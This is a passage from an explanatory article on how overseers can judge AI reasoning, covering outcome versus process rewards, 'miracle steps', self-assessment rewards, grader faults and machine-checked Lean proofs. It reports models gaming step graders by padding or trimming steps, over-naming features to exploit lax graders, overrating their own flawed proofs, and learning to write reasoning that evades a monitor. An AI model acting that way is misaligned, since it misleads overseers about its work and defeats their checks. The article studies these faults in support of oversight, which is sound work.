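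Ren and colleagues conjecture that training encourages guessing, because outcome reward sometimes rewards a guess and never rewards giving up. They suggest penalizing faulty reasoning, though they have not tested this. Another option is to give a small reward for declining to answer. If declining gets 0.2 and a right answer gets 1, a guess with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.1, so the model does better by declining. But if the reward for declining is too large, the model may learn to give up on questions it could solve.

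When a reasoning trace is a rationalization, the overseer needs to find the real source of the answer, for example by removing a hint or reversing the question. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for one possible source, memorization, by making a small model answer without any reasoning and listing its 64 most likely answers. When the model's solution to a problem contained a *miracle step*, a sudden jump to a correct result with no valid derivation, the right answer was on the list 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solution. The model could apparently often reach the answer without its argument, perhaps because it had memorized the answer.

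Until the overseer knows the source of the answer, they should not use the trace to justify a decision to the person it affects or to predict what the model will do next. Rewarding the model for a more convincing trace would make the problem worse, because the new trace could hide that source better.

The overseer should confirm that a local fault is real before asking for a repair, since readers rejected Heegner's correct proof partly because they could not follow it. A separate checker should then read the whole repaired argument, because a change in one place can break another. The model's own assessment is a poor substitute for this check. Shao and colleagues found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when a separate grader easily found errors.

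They changed this by rewarding accurate self-assessment. Leaving out a condition on the format, the reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of its reasons

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. Suppose a proof has a sound plan but omits some details, so it scores 0.5. If the model admits this and gives good reasons, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims the proof is complete, its self-assessment is off by 0.5 and it earns at most 0.50. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the proof is worthless and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The model therefore does best by fixing its errors and next best by admitting them. After training, several rounds of self-criticism and revision improved its scores on olympiad problems, according to the same grader.

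For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept revising each proof until it passed 64 separate readings or had been through 16 rounds. If one reading has a 5% chance of catching a subtle error, 64 independent readings would all miss it about 4% of the time (0.95⁶⁴). But readings by the same model aren't independent, so one reading by a different checker may be more useful than another 64 by the same model.

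When a model's reasoning is tacit, its stated argument can't show that an answer is right, so overseers have to rely on the model's record. If a model answers n test questions without a mistake, a common rule of thumb puts its true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that answers 100 questions correctly could therefore still have an error rate of 3%. The rule applies only to questions like those in the test. Severi's judgment, for example, was good on familiar problems but failed when he extended it to surfaces and to curves of high genus.

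An overseer should also not conclude from a bad trace that a model lacks an ability. This matters most when the ability is dangerous. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about making a weapon, but its explanation is nonsense. Until tests show otherwise, anyone who wants to rely on the answer should assume it was luck, but anyone deciding whether the model is safe to release should assume it can do the task.

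### Better reasoning or tidier text?

Outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to game when the answer key is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. But it doesn't teach a model which steps were good. Process checking can, though its graders are usually AI models, which also make mistakes.

A model in training may learn to exploit those faults. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which models raised their scores from the grader by adding many correct but unnecessary steps, or by writing very few steps, without getting more answers right. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a bonus for good-looking steps in failed attempts can favor fluent but incorrect reasoning.

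The usual way of training step graders may also bias them toward right answers. To label a step automatically, developers often have a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model often repairs a bad step, so the step gets a good label. Sun and colleagues suspect this is one reason four specialized grading models caught only 42% to 68% of the flaws in the study's solutions with right answers.

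Mang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with outcome reward and another with a grader that scored whole solutions from 0 to 10. For each problem, the grader used a separate list of criteria, such as whether the solution checks that it never divides by zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and later judged which solutions were sound.

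Each model then made 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME. The model trained with outcome reward found at least one right answer with sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with the new reward. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

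The share of problems with at least one right answer, regardless of reasoning, also rose from about 58% to 84%, so tidier text alone can't explain all of the improvement. The gain in sound solutions is less certain because Gemini both helped train the grader and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. A manual check found no sign that Gemini's ratings were biased toward either model.

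Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this uncertainty by choosing a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The program works out which features really determine each decision. A small model explains the decision by naming features, and its score combines precision, the share of the named features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that it names:

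score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.731 before this training. The researchers then trained copies of it with different graders and tracked the true score with the exact program.

| What the grader rewarded | Score reported by the grader | True score |
|---|---|---|
| **The exact score** | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| **Naming enough features to settle the decision** | 0.940 | 0.667 |
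| **Recall only** | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| **The right decision only** | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two graders in the middle did not penalize the model for naming irrelevant features, so it learned to name too many. In one case it named eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 but its precision was 3/8, for a true score of about 0.55. A grader that checked only whether the named features were enough would have given it full marks. The grader that rewarded only the decision gave the model little to learn from, because nearly every attempt already had the right decision. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the attempts earned the same reward.

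An overseer can check a grader for such faults before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each grader pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The grader that rewarded only the decision did no better than chance, and the one that ignored irrelevant features chose the worse explanation about a fifth of the time. These error rates, together with whether a grader tended to score too high or too low, helped predict what would go wrong. The direction of the damage was the same in repeated experiments, but its size varied. An AI judge did no harm in this task, but the task involved a 4-billion-parameter model explaining access rules, so the result may not hold for a leading model proving theorems.

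Even the exact grader measured only whether an explanation matched the rules, not whether it described how the model had reached its decision. Process checking can therefore produce a correct trace that is still a rationalization. Yu and colleagues tried to train for faithfulness more directly by adding a reward for traces that influenced the model's answer. The traces became more influential, and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding traces that let another model work out the answer without seeing the question had similar benefits. Models could have earned this reward by copying the question into the trace, but the improvement remained after the researchers removed the copied passages.

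Yu and colleagues also increased the trace's influence on eight tasks where it had almost none. They first trained the model on traces written by a stronger model, then used ordinary outcome reward. With 64 examples, the trace's influence reached about 0.4 on their scale, compared with 0.05 without any, though an influential trace can still be wrong. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

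Several studies combine rewards for right answers with checks of the reasoning steps. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding a check of the steps raised accuracy on harder problems by 4% to 5%. Giving credit for a right answer only when the steps were also valid worked well too. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer made a model worse than before training at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of a set of facts. Giving the steps a weight of 20% reversed the decline. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that optimizing a step grader's scores directly was unstable. They used the scores only to choose training examples, keeping right answers with good steps and wrong answers with bad ones, and both answers and reasoning improved.

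Together, these experiments favor process checking if the grader can reliably tell good steps from bad ones and the final answer still counts. If the grader is unreliable, rewarding only the final answer may be safer. Overseers should also keep one checker out of training. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained against a monitor learned to write reasoning that evaded it. A checker not used in training might help overseers notice this.

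### When results are enough

Some people argue that overseers should focus less on traces and more on results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive" to talk about what models can do than about how they do it. That is reasonable when someone can check the result. Anyone can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculation, and it would still be valid if the model explained it badly.

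Most questions don't have answers like that. An overseer can't check a forecast until the event happens, or a medical recommendation until its effects on the patient are known. Even "yes, the conjecture is true" is hard to verify without a proof. In these cases the overseer has to rely on the argument, the model's record, or both. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that what matters is whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether we call that reasoning. A good record on similar questions can show this without a reasoning trace.

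Sometimes people want the argument for its own sake. Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement is true, and thought it would be a disaster for mathematics because people invent new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that merely generating correct proofs is not yet a contribution to mathematics. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula holds can accept the oracle's answer, but a mathematician who wants to solve the next problem needs an argument that people can learn from.

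### What a machine-checked proof settles

With a proof assistant such as Lean, nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof. Lean checked every step of the proof that Axiom Math's agents produced in 2026 for the classification of finite simple groups. If the formal statement and definitions match what mathematicians mean, the theorem is settled, even if the agents' traces made no sense or the agents often got stuck.

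The Lean proof does not show that the original published arguments were correct, and the agents had to avoid one of them. Weatherall and Wolfson cite the philosopher Fenner Tanswell's related point that mathematicians can usually formalize an informal proof in many different ways. An overseer therefore has to compare a model's written proof with its Lean proof, as the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed.

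A finished proof also doesn't show how reliable the model is without Lean. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain lemma on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is more than 99%, and Lean will reject all the failures. The finished proof looks the same as one the model found on its first try. If the same model drafted legal advice with a 1% success rate, about 99 of every 100 drafts would be bad, and nothing would reject them. An overseer who wants to use the model for such work should ask how many attempts Lean rejected, and test the model on the new task without a proof assistant.
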